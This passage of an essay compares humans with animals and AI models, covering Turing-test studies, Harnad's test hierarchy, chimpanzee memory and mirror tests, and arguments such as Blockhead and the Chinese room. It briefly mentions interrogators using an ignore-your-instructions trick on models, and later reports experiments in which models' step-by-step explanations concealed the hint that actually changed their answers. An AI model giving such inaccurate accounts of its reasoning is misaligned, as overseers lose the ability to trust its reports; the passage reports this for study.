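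Interrogators still could not pick out the two language models more often than by guessing. LLaMa's win rate was almost the same as in the shorter games. GPT-5 won 59% of the time, which is just outside the range expected from guessing and lower than GPT-4.5's 73%. Because the model changed as well as the game length, we can't tell whether the extra time caused the difference. ELIZA did worse than before.

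This makes it harder to explain GPT-4-Turbo's failure by time alone. Temtsin and colleagues emphasize the absence of a time limit, but their games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, slightly less than those in the longer study, and they found no link between the length of a game and whether the interrogator was right. They also used an older model and a different prompt, which asked the model to play a student who answered in up to two sentences of "formal language" with frequent grammatical errors. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

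### How a machine can seem more human than a human

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games (its win rate) and the actual human in only 27%. The likelihood ratio for a chosen player being human was therefore 0.27 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.37, so being chosen was evidence of being the machine. Someone who knew only the interrogator's choice would do better to bet that the other player was human.

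This is not a paradox, because interrogators compare players with their own ideas of a human being and a machine, rather than with human beings as they really are, and a player can fit the first idea better than most people do. Jones and Bergen add that two human witnesses would also differ in how convincing they were. They did not have pairs of people compete against each other, which would have been useful. If some people regularly beat other people three times out of four, then GPT-4.5 falls within the normal human range, and it would count as a match under a rule such as the one Feather and colleagues propose for animals. If nobody does, GPT-4.5's success rate distinguishes it from people.

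The human witnesses were also at a disadvantage, because nobody had told them what sort of character would be convincing. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The plain prompt is closer to what the human witnesses received, and with it both models lost more often than they won.

Jones and Bergen do not think the prompt deserves the credit, because every AI system needs some kind of programming or instruction, and developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. The answer seems to depend on which ability is being tested. The games with the persona show that GPT-4.5 can keep up a humanlike conversation for at least a few minutes. But the researchers did much of the work of figuring out how to seem human when they wrote and selected the prompt. Bergen draws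 a similar distinction in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the study, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

### What the interrogators looked for

Turing imagined questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic, but interrogators in the five-minute games mostly made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61% of games and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

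Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as a random string of letters, or tried a known trick for making a language model break its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had read so far. Few did either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen point out that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model trained on their writing can easily imitate it.

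When interrogators explained their choices, they most often cited the witness's style of writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some could offer only a feeling. Choices were among the most accurate when interrogators cited how directly a witness dealt with questions or a witness's ignorance. Witnesses who did not know something that an AI would be expected to know were usually human. Even ELIZA benefited from expectations about AI, since some interrogators thought it too rude or sarcastic to be one.

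For these reasons Jones and Bergen consider the game more a test of humanlikeness than a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, discussing a sonnet might have been the hardest part of seeming human. People now expect a machine to know more than they do, so showing intelligence is no longer enough to convince them that they are talking to a person. The reference case in the Turing-style criterion has therefore shifted without anyone deciding to change it, and equal win rates from different decades may not mean the same thing.

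### Judges who only read, and judges that are machines

An interrogator can follow up an evasive answer, as Turing's examiner did with the winter's day, but someone who only reads the transcript cannot. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, measured how much this matters using 500 transcripts from an earlier two-player test, half of them with human witnesses. They gave the transcripts to 109 undergraduates, who read 50 each, and to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

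The original interrogators had been right about 65% of the time. The readers were right 49% of the time, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, as judges, were right 36% and 31% of the time. Readers took the most convincing GPT-4 witness for a human in 78% of cases, but real humans in only 58%. GPT-4 judged the same witness to be human in 71% of cases and real humans in only 35%, but it identified ELIZA as an AI every time.

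Reversing all of GPT-4's verdicts would have made them right about 64% of the time, nearly as often as the verdicts of the people who had asked the questions. GPT-4 evidently detected a real difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Rathi and colleagues suggest that a model whose own output imitates human writing may lack a fine enough representation to tell the two apart.

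The accuracy lost by only reading is harder to measure. The readers were students, while the original interrogators had come through social media, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups. But Rathi and colleagues note that the readers were about as accurate as the interrogators on humans and ELIZA and less accurate only on the GPT witnesses, which suggests that only reading does make language models harder to spot. The readers also did worse on longer transcripts, probably because the original interrogators could stop early when a witness was easy to identify, so the longest transcripts were the hard cases.

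### Harnad's hierarchy

All these experiments compare what people and machines can type in a few minutes. Harnad places such tests in a hierarchy in which each higher level requires a closer match with a human being.

| Level | What the machine must match | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| t1, "toy" models | Some fragment of what people do, such as playing chess | A starting point, below the hierarchy proper |
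| T2, the pen pal | Everything a person can do in written words, for a lifetime if need be | The whole range of language |
| T3, the robot | Everything a person can do in the world, as well as in words | Perception, movement and dealings with actual things |
| T4, internal function | The workings of the body and brain, though possibly in synthetic materials | Parts that surgeons could swap with a person's own |
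| T5, physical identity | Every physical property, down to the molecules | Real biological material |

The small t marks a difference in kind between producing part of human behaviour and producing all of it. Engineers can produce a part in many ways, most of which would be no use for producing the rest. A chess program, for instance, does not need to have anything in common with a human player except its moves. There are fewer ways to produce everything a person does, so a machine that managed it would be less likely to use a method unlike a person's. Each step up should therefore lower the probability that a machine without the process would pass, which raises the likelihood ratio and makes a pass stronger evidence.

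By this standard GPT-4.5 has not passed T2, which must run much longer than five or fifteen minutes. Harnad rejects the idea that a machine could pass in a single evening, and he regards fooling 70% of people once as scientifically meaningless. To pass, a machine must really have a pen pal's abilities and be able to use them with many correspondents over many years. Nobody has run such a test, although Jones and Bergen propose games of an hour or several hours as a next step.

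Harnad thinks even a lifelong pen pal would be too weak a test. A correspondent might enclose a photograph or a blue object and ask for comments. Many language models can now describe a photograph, but none can physically handle what is in the envelope. He argues that words must be connected to the things they refer to through seeing and handling those things, not only through other words. He is also persuaded by John Searle's Chinese room argument that a computer could pass T2 without understanding anything. He therefore sets the standard at T3, which he had earlier named the *Total Turing Test*. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, offered $100,000 for passing a version of it. A later proposal, the Truly Total Turing Test, would also require the machine to develop its human abilities by itself.

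Harnad argues against going on to T4. He accepts that some details of the brain must be essential to having a mind, but says that others are not and that nobody can tell which. He imagines someone who has known nine friends for forty years and learns that all of them are artificial. Three would look wrong inside if a surgeon opened them up, three have the right internal workings but are made of synthetic materials, and three are physically identical to human beings. All nine cry when someone hurts them. Harnad asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights because of the discovery, and expects the answer to be none.

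The example makes a stronger case about how to treat the nine friends than about what they are. One can refuse to take away a friend's rights because a mistake would be terrible, and still think the friend with a humanlike brain is more likely than the others to feel pain. Kary and Mahner would presumably find T3 insufficient, since a robot could pass it without a working brain, but a functionalist could accept it.

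Harnad allows each species its own hierarchy, so Church and Guilhardi's model of how rats time their meals would count as a toy model in the rat's. But he requires the candidate at every level to be man-made. His purpose is to test explanations of how minds work, and a creature that nobody built or understood would not test any explanation. This restriction makes sense for an engineer who wants to know whether a design reproduces a mind. An investigator who wants to know whether a particular animal or machine remembers or feels pain has no reason to adopt it, and can compare either a chimpanzee or a robot with a human.

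## Comparing an animal with a competent adult human

An animal cannot type answers to an interrogator, so Turing's game is no use with a chimpanzee or a monkey. The investigator has to find something that animals and people both do, and then use its cause in people to infer its cause in the animal.

### The argument from analogy

Hume stated the rule behind this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He inferred like minds from like actions, then added that if the mental operations are alike, their causes must be alike too. When someone proposes a hypothesis to explain a mental operation common to people and animals, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". For example, a dog learns from experience to keep away from fire. A philosopher who explains a person's caution about fire by subtle reasoning has to credit the dog with the same reasoning or find a simpler explanation for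 both.

Hume expected the simpler explanation to be correct. He complained that philosophers' theories of thinking were often too refined for children and ordinary people, let alone animals. Applying the rule can therefore lead an investigator to attribute simpler thinking to people, as well as more sophisticated thinking to animals.

The naturalist George Romanes, a protégé of Charles Darwin, based the argument on his own mind in *Animal Intelligence* (1882). He knew by introspection which of his mental states went with which of his actions, and when an animal acted similarly, he inferred a similar state. He applied this inference only to animals that learn from their own experience. He accepted that the analogy weakens as animals become less like people, but he thought that anyone who sees an ant apparently in a rage must either credit it with something like rage or stop considering the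 question.

The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan distrusted the anecdotes that made up much of Romanes' evidence, but he accepted the form of the argument and set out its two steps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* explains. The first step goes from one's own mind to other people's, on the principle that similar behaviour has similar psychological causes. The second goes from people to other species on the same principle. Morgan thought this method was biased towards finding human minds in animals, so he added his canon, a rule for preferring explanations that involve simpler faculties.

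### Does the human act have the cause people think?

Around 2000, the psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Steve Giambrone challenged the argument's starting point, the human case. Suppose a woman sees someone glance to one side and turns to look the same way. If asked why, she says she wanted to know what the other person had seen. But many animals also turn to look where others are looking, and an evolutionarily old mechanism that simply turns the head could be at work in her too. Her thought about what the other person saw might accompany the movement or come just after it, without causing it.

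On Povinelli and Giambrone's account, human ancestors behaved in many of these ways long before they could think about minds. When people acquired that ability, they used it largely to reinterpret things they already did. On this view, the woman does resemble a chimpanzee that follows someone's gaze, but the resemblance comes from a mechanism older than the ability to think about minds, so it is not evidence that the chimpanzee thinks about what anyone sees.

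Fear may be a similar case. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has argued that in humans and other mammals, a "defensive survival circuit" controls much of what people call the fear response, and that this circuit is separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience. When a hiker jumps back from a snake and feels afraid, the feeling may not have caused the jump.

The likelihood ratio compares how often people perform an act when they have a mental process with how often they would perform it without that process. Watching people who have the process supplies only the first probability. If the woman would have turned her head just as reliably without the thought, the ratio is 1, and a chimpanzee turning its head is no evidence of the thought, however human the movement looks.

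Appealing to the close relationship between humans and chimpanzees does not help much here. The argument is that they more likely inherited one cause of a shared behaviour than each evolved its own, because that is the simpler explanation. But Povinelli and Giambrone also propose a shared cause. They disagree with those who make this argument about which of the two processes in the human is shared.

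Another reply is that the doubt applies to some humans too. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, note that one-year-olds, like apes, cannot explain why they point at something. Yet researchers have credited infants who point with a wish to share their interest, while calling similar pointing by apes ambiguous. This is a fair complaint about consistency, though a sceptic could answer it by doubting infants as well.

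Leavens and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour can never confirm a hidden mental cause in any species. They compare the inference to reasoning that because rain makes Sue wet, a wet Sue must have been rained on, when she could have got wet in many other ways. Other causes are possible, but finding her wet is still evidence of rain unless she is just as likely to be wet on dry days.

The most useful reply to Povinelli and Giambrone is that their question is about humans, so researchers can study it in humans. If people behave differently when a process is absent, the behaviour is evidence about that process. The two best-known comparisons between people and animals do not include this check.

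### Ayumu's memory for numerals

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported a memory test in which a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students. They had first taught three chimpanzee mothers and their three offspring to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the test, five of the numerals appeared in random positions. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares replaced them, and the chimpanzee or student had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they covered. Someone touching squares at random would get the whole sequence right once in 120 attempts.

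Science News' *Chimp Champ* reports that Ayumu and the students were both right about 80% of the time when they had 650 milliseconds to look. At 210 milliseconds, barely long enough for a person to move their eyes once, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%. By the Turing-style criterion, Ayumu was therefore humanlike at the longer exposure but not at the shorter one, even though only the students' performance had changed.

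The comparison was also unequal because Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions before the researchers took the scores, while the nine human participants had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy on five numerals after practice. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reports that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students to about 90% accuracy. The original claim had spread widely by then. The blogger Jason Collins repeated it and published a correction twelve years later, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (2024).

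Roberts and Quillinan tested more people in *The Chimp Challenge* by turning the task into an online game, which recorded about 16,500 trials by some 170 players. On five numerals at 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score. This result overstates how well people do in general, because the researchers picked out players who were already doing well. The game was also easier than the original task, since the five numerals were always 1 to 5, with no gaps in the sequence.

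Practice may not fully explain the results on the harder versions. Ayumu reportedly managed eight numerals at 210 milliseconds with 80% accuracy. Online players who tried nine at that speed succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts (3%), and the best player succeeded in 18%. But half of all players completed no more than 24 trials of any kind, far less practice than Ayumu had. In a slower version, the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one. *Primate Memory* reports that people improved at this version with heavy practice, but that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on nine numerals.

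These results leave little doubt that Ayumu can do the task of remembering where the numerals were, but they don't show whether he does it the same way people do. Roberts and Quillinan found that people did worse when the numerals were farther apart, which suggests that people were trying to look at each numeral in turn. They also cite eye-tracking research in which chimpanzees glanced more often and more briefly than people, so Ayumu may take in more of the screen in the time available.

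Matsuzawa has suggested that Ayumu has something like photographic memory. Science News Explores' *Chimp's gift for numbers* describes a stranger idea from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Ayumu might associate each numeral with a colour, as some people do, still see the colour after the numeral has gone, and remember a series of colours.

Read and colleagues doubt that the task measures working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, in either species. The experimenters varied how long the numerals were visible but not how long Ayumu had to wait before answering, so a brief after-image might be enough to do the task. Matsuzawa counters with an anecdote in which a noise distracted Ayumu during a trial, and about ten seconds later the chimpanzee turned back to the screen and touched all five squares correctly. One chance interruption is weak evidence, but researchers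 could easily create such delays on purpose.

Even a real difference in scores might not be due to memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, a later study with two-digit numerals, included trials in which the numerals stayed in view. Even then, the chimpanzees did worse with longer sequences, so part of their difficulty was putting the numerals in order. Only the additional errors they made when the numerals were masked can be evidence of a memory limit.

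### The mirror test

Nobody disputes that people use some kind of memory in the numeral test. The cause of human performance in the mirror test is less clear. People who see paint on their forehead in a mirror usually touch their own forehead, and in 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup asked whether chimpanzees would do the same.

Gallup gave four chimpanzees ten days with a mirror. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but after a few days they used it to look at parts of themselves they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted an odourless red dye above one eye and on the opposite ear. After waking, they rarely touched the marks until the mirror came back, and then they touched them often. Two chimpanzees with no experience of mirrors did not, which suggests the others were responding to what they saw and not to the feel of the dye. Monkeys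 failed the test.

Some orangutans have since passed the mirror test. One of three Asian elephants passed in 2006 and two of five magpies in 2008, although a later attempt to repeat the magpie result failed. In 2019 three of four cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, passed by scraping their throats after seeing a parasite-like mark there in a mirror.

Researchers disagree about what animals show when they pass the mirror test. Gallup took passing as a sign of self-awareness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) notes that an animal could recognise its own body without being aware of its own mind. Human adults are aware of both, so investigators cannot use human success to determine which kind of awareness the test requires.

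Failures are even harder to interpret. Gorillas tend to avoid eye contact, which they treat as a threat, so they may not look at the mirror for long enough. Dogs rely more on smell, and they spend less time sniffing their own urine than other dogs' urine. This may be a form of self-recognition, though a dog could also lose interest in a familiar smell without recognising it as its own.

An animal must also care about the mark. Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, observed rhesus monkeys that had surgical implants on their heads for brain recordings. In front of a mirror, these monkeys consistently directed their behaviour at themselves and soon stopped treating the reflection as another monkey. A monkey may care about a large implant but not about a dab of paint. Human children can fail too. In a 2011 study, only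 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and 6 years touched or removed a mark that they could see in a mirror, and nobody concluded that the other 80 lacked a sense of self.

In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner trained three pigeons to do something very like passing the mirror test. In less than about two weeks, they taught the birds two separate skills. One was to peck at blue dots stuck to parts of their bodies that they could see. The other was to use a mirror to find where a blue dot had flashed behind them, then turn and peck the spot. The researchers then stuck a dot on each bird's breast and fitted a bib that hid it from direct view. The pigeons pecked towards the dot when the mirror was available, but seldom did so without it.

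Epstein, Lanza and Skinner concluded that the birds' training explained the behaviour without any appeal to self-awareness. If so, a trained animal may well touch a mark whether or not it has a concept of itself, so the touch is weak evidence that it has one. The result has less bearing on Gallup's chimpanzees, because nobody had trained them to touch marks or to find things with mirrors. However, they had ten days to learn, and they may have worked out for themselves roughly what the pigeons learned through training.

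An animal may also understand what it has learned. Leavens and colleagues make this point about social skills, and it also applies to mirrors. People have to learn how mirrors work, and experience may be how a child, a chimpanzee or even a pigeon comes to understand that the body in the mirror is its own. The pigeons show that an investigator needs to know a specimen's history before deciding how much weight to give its performance.

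### Seen and unseen cues

A comparison can meet Povinelli and Giambrone's objection more directly if researchers know how people behave both with and without the process. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, found such a case in vision. People can respond to an image shown too briefly for them to notice, and in some tasks this response is the opposite of their response to an image they see.

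The researchers showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. The star was easy to see in some trials, but in others it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds before another image masked it, and the participants reported no awareness of it.

When people could see the star, they soon learned to choose the opposite chest, but when they could not, they did significantly worse than chance. The unseen star evidently drew them to its own side, and because they did not know it was there, they could not use the rule to correct themselves.

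Rhesus monkeys produced the same two results. They learned the rule with visible stars, but with the briefest ones they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. By the calculation used earlier for Turing-test win rates, a score this close to 50% falls outside the usual range for guessing only after about 240 trials. Ben-Haim and colleagues put the probability of such a result from guessing at 0.00018.

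They found the same reversal in a second task, which Gutfreund (2024) describes in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*. The monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on one side of a screen just after a cue appeared on the other. Compared with no cue, a 400-millisecond cue made them quicker to find the target, and a 17-millisecond cue made them slower.

### Why a matching pattern is stronger evidence than a matching score

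The monkeys' success with visible stars is not very informative by itself, because almost any animal that can learn would eventually choose the opposite chest. Their errors with the brief stars are much harder to explain. Suppose a monkey had only one way of using the star, which worked less well as the star became harder to see. Its accuracy would fall towards 50% and stay there, since an animal that gets no information from the star can only guess. To fall below 50%, a monkey has to detect the star and respond to it wrongly.

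Some invented figures show how much the errors add. Suppose that monkeys would succeed with visible stars in 90% of experiments, whether they had one way of processing the star or two, as people have. With brief stars, monkeys with two ways would fall clearly below chance in 80% of experiments, and monkeys with one way would do so in 5%, by bad luck.

| Result | Two ways of processing | One way | Likelihood ratio |
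|---|---|---|---|
| Success with visible stars | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Below chance with brief stars | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.045 | 16 |

All of the evidence comes from the failures. Averaging the two kinds of trial into one score would have hidden it, because many combinations of success and failure produce the same average.

Errors can be just as revealing about memory. In one Kyoto experiment that Matsuzawa describes, chimpanzees saw three numerals, such as 3, 5 and 8, and had to touch them in order. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the 3, the computer swapped the 5 and the 8. The chimpanzees often then touched the 8, which was now where the 5 had been. A chimpanzee that looked for each numeral in turn would have found the 5 in its new place. The mistake shows that the chimpanzee had memorised the positions and planned its movements before it began, which a correct answer in an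 ordinary trial could not show.

*Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction* takes a similar approach to working memory. Thirteen zoo chimpanzees searched for food in an array of containers and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The researchers looked at the chimpanzees' success and also at characteristic signs of working memory, including the effect of distraction. Such signs could help settle whether Ayumu and the practised students rely on the same kind of memory, which cannot be determined from their matching scores.

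A matching pattern favours one explanation over another only if the two predict different patterns, and Gutfreund proposes a rival explanation that predicts the same one. Monkeys have an innate tendency to look towards a sudden flash, and they can learn to override it if the flash is noticeable enough. That would produce both results whether or not they experience anything. The results would therefore be equally likely whether the monkeys have two ways of processing with experience or two without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

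Gutfreund also calls the argument circular. Ben-Haim and colleagues know that people are aware of the longer cues because people say so, but the question is whether an animal that responds like a person also feels like one. "Circular" seems too strong, since the researchers assumed that what goes with awareness in people also goes with it in monkeys, not that monkeys are aware of anything. This assumption is the second of Morgan's two steps. The experiment provides better evidence for it, but the argument still depends on it.

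The human evidence does not fully answer Povinelli and Giambrone either. A longer exposure makes people aware of the star, but it also sends a stronger signal through the brain. The stronger signal might cause both the awareness and the correct choice, in which case awareness would not contribute to the choice even in people. The psychologist Robert Hampton thinks research on consciousness will progress only when somebody specifies an effect of consciousness that cannot happen without it, and he sees no convincing proposal so far.

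The results may still be some evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal consciousness compares the ability to use information to a fever, and experience to influenza. Each can occur without the other, yet a fever is still evidence of influenza. In people, the rule-following response to the star goes with awareness, and the automatic response goes with its absence. Someone who thinks this connection probably holds in other primates can reasonably take the results as evidence that the monkeys see the star consciously. For someone with no view on whether it holds, the experiment is good evidence for two kinds of visual processing and much weaker evidence for experience.

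### When the conditions are unequal

Even a well-chosen performance is hard to interpret if the animal and the human perform it in different circumstances. This is especially serious in studies that compare apes with human children. Researchers use children because they have had less schooling and speak less than adults, but the children have still had a human upbringing.

Leavens and colleagues reviewed nine studies that credited children with better social understanding than apes. In all nine, the children and apes differed in their surroundings, their relevant experience, the way researchers recruited them and the test procedure, and in eight they also differed in age. The table gives examples, some of which apply to all nine studies and some to a single study.

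| Condition | Apes | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Rearing | Mostly in institutions, with little exposure to human gestures | In homes where people pointed at things every day |
| Setting | Tested in cages | Not caged |
| Recruitment | Whichever captive apes were available | Mostly families who answered advertisements |
| Age in a study of communication about absent objects | 6 to 31 years | 1 year |
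| Distance from an out-of-reach object | 6 metres | Under 2 metres |
| What they could hope to get in the same study | Food | Toys |

The last two rows come from a study of whether apes and one-year-olds would point from where they were or first go as close as possible. About half the children pointed without moving closer, but none of the ten apes did. The researchers inferred that only humans grasp what they and another person both have in mind. But the apes might have moved closer simply because six metres is a long way to point. When Leavens and colleagues put food at about the children's distance from 166 chimpanzees, roughly half of the chimpanzees signalled from where they were. This result removes the main ground for saying that apes and infants point for different reasons, although the two studies differed in too many ways to show that the reasons are the same.

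Rearing can make as large a difference. In another of the nine studies, children aged two and a half to three did better than apes at using a person's pointing to find a hidden object. But two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among people and did about as well as the children. The difference was hidden because the researchers averaged their scores with those of apes raised in institutions. Two animals are a small sample, but even human infants take about nine months to learn to follow a point to something nearby, and almost twice as long if it is behind them. An ape that sees people point for a few minutes on one or two afternoons has had much less opportunity to learn.

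A human experimenter adds to the difference. The child deals with a member of its own species, often with no barrier between them, whereas the ape has to interpret the gestures of another species through bars or mesh. There is evidence that barriers make even dogs, which live with people, perform worse. The Kyoto laboratory avoids some of this by having chimpanzees work at an automated screen with little direct human involvement, but researchers cannot do this when testing whether an ape understands pointing.

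These inequalities affect the likelihood ratio because an ape's failure counts against a process only to the extent that an ape with the process would have succeeded under the same conditions. Suppose an ape must choose between two cups after a person points to the one with food in it. An ape that does not understand pointing will choose wrongly half the time. If 90% of children choose correctly, and the investigator assumes that an ape that understood would do equally well, a wrong choice has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. But if a caged ape with the same capacity and no experience of pointing would choose correctly only 55% of the time, the ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9, and the mistake is hardly evidence. These figures are invented, but using the children's success rate to interpret the ape's failure is a real error.

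Leavens and colleagues recommend comparing members of one species that were raised differently, and training animals for long periods before concluding that their species cannot do something. As far as they could discover, every ape that has grown up in close contact with people has learned to point. But apes that researchers raised at home and spoke to much as they would to children did not acquire even a modest spoken vocabulary. Leavens and colleagues accept this as a true difference between apes and humans.

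## What success and failure against the human standard do not show

An ape can fail a comparison with children because it is caged, not because of a limit in its mind. Philosophers have described several ways a machine can pass a comparison with adults for reasons unrelated to thinking.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, which philosophers call *Blockhead*, that converses by looking up replies in a gigantic table. Its programmers have listed every sensible message an interrogator might type first, with a good reply to each. They have done the same for every sensible message that might follow each reply, and so on for as long as the test lasts. When a message arrives, the machine finds the entry that matches the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply, without working anything out.

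Blockhead would pass a Turing test as easily as the people who filled in its table. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues from this case that whatever behaviour an investigator takes as the mark of intelligence, some system could produce it by a method nobody would call intelligent.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose an interrogator has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. A table covering n turns then needs about 1,000ⁿ entries. Four turns need a trillion, and 27 turns need 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

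In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that Block's lookup table is impossibly large, but thinks Block needed only to show that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour in principle. How large such a system must be is a separate question. Maudlin adds that language models prove such a system can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

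Blockhead, an imagined machine that passes by looking up stored replies, refutes the definition of thinking as playing Turing's game well, even if it is too large to build. But if good play is treated only as evidence of thinking, a machine that nobody can build does very little to raise the probability that an unthinking machine would pass. Lookup is a practical worry when a test is short or its questions have leaked. A student who has seen the exam paper can pass from memory, and so can a program whose training data included the same questions.

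### The Chinese room

An investigator who opened up Blockhead would find the lookup table and withdraw the verdict. John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument goes further, because Searle holds that no program, however sophisticated, would be enough for understanding.

Searle imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back based on the shapes of the ones he receives, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

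The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single component of a computer to understand Chinese, so perhaps the whole room understands it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply can deny that a person must understand everything their brain carries out.

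Paul and Patricia Churchland gave a different reply to Searle in 1990. They imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Kary and Mahner object that the comparison is unfair. Visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, so a hand-held magnet never meets the conditions for producing it in Maxwell's theory, whereas Searle allows the symbols to move at whatever pace the program needs.

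They are right about the physics, but letting the room run at any pace also makes it very hard to imagine. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that interrogators could not pick out in Jones and Bergen's games, performs roughly 800 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word. A person doing one operation a second would need over 25,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word. Most people who feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese are probably picturing someone with a few cards and a slim manual, and their intuition may not apply to a room that does this much computation.

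Test performance cannot settle whether a computer understands. Anyone persuaded by Searle already thinks that a computer that passed would do so without understanding, and so learns nothing from a pass. Searle's argument does not challenge many simpler attributions. A computer that correctly recalls where five numerals appeared has done that memory task, whether or not it understands what a numeral is.

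### Machines built to copy the signs

Someone can accept that a machine might understand or feel and still distrust its performance because of how people made it. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) develop this idea in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* by comparing a robot with an alien. Both are "behaviorally sophisticated", meaning capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. The alien steps out of a spaceship, the robot comes off a factory floor, and they greet you equally warmly.

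Schwitzgebel and Pober would assume by default that the alien is conscious. They suppose that beings with sophisticated behaviour have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If humans were among the very few such beings with experiences, that would be inexplicable luck, as it would be if the Earth lay at the exact centre of the universe.

That default does not apply to a robot whose designers copied human behaviour to impress an audience. The designers' aim explains why the robot greets people, so the greeting gives little reason to infer friendliness or any other feeling. Maudlin makes a similar point about fruit. A glance is usually enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but a shopper who knows that skilled people make imitation apples should look more closely.

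The effect on the likelihood ratio can be large. Suppose a being that grieves would give a moving account of grief 90% of the time when asked. A being that neither grieves nor has ever encountered human grief might do so 1% of the time, which gives a ratio of 90. A machine that does not grieve but has learned from thousands of people's descriptions might do so 85% of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 1.06. The figures are invented, but they show how the same account can be strong evidence of grief when the speaker has never encountered human grief, yet almost no evidence when the speaker has learned from human descriptions of it.

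*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that people judge one another by behaviour and interaction. If a perfect mimic does equally well, anyone who treats it differently must be relying on something outside the interaction, which the paper takes to be a metaphysical commitment. Schwitzgebel and Pober rely on the robot's history, which is outside the interaction but is ordinary evidence. A shopkeeper who learns that a banknote came from a forger's workshop has good reason to doubt it, even if it looks perfect.

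A better reply is that copying a sign well enough might require the process behind it. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) raises the possibility that researchers will find mechanisms behind an AI system's mimicry that are functionally equivalent to those in the human brain. Mimicry would still make the outward signs weak evidence, but the discovery of such mechanisms could compensate for that weakness. This is compatible with Schwitzgebel and Pober's conclusion, since they defend doubt about whether such robots are conscious, not a firm denial.

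In slides for an earlier talk, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say that their argument does not apply to AI built on principles other than mimicry. A program that learned chess only by playing against itself, for example, has not copied anyone's moves. They also say that mimics that began to evolve independently of what they copied would be an intermediate case.

Developers can also make behaviour a weaker sign of mind without meaning to fool anyone. Many language models are trained partly on human raters' choices between possible answers. Konigsberg points out that raters prefer answers that seem thoughtful and intelligent, so training strengthens whatever gives that impression. Testers who then treat the same impression as proof of intelligence are crediting the model again for what the raters already rewarded.

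Asking a machine to explain its answer does not necessarily reveal how it reached that answer. Konigsberg describes experiments in which researchers hinted to language models that a particular answer was correct. The hint changed the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons in their step-by-step explanations and never mentioned the hint. The investigator therefore had to check the explanations like any other performance.

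### Do people care how a machine does it?

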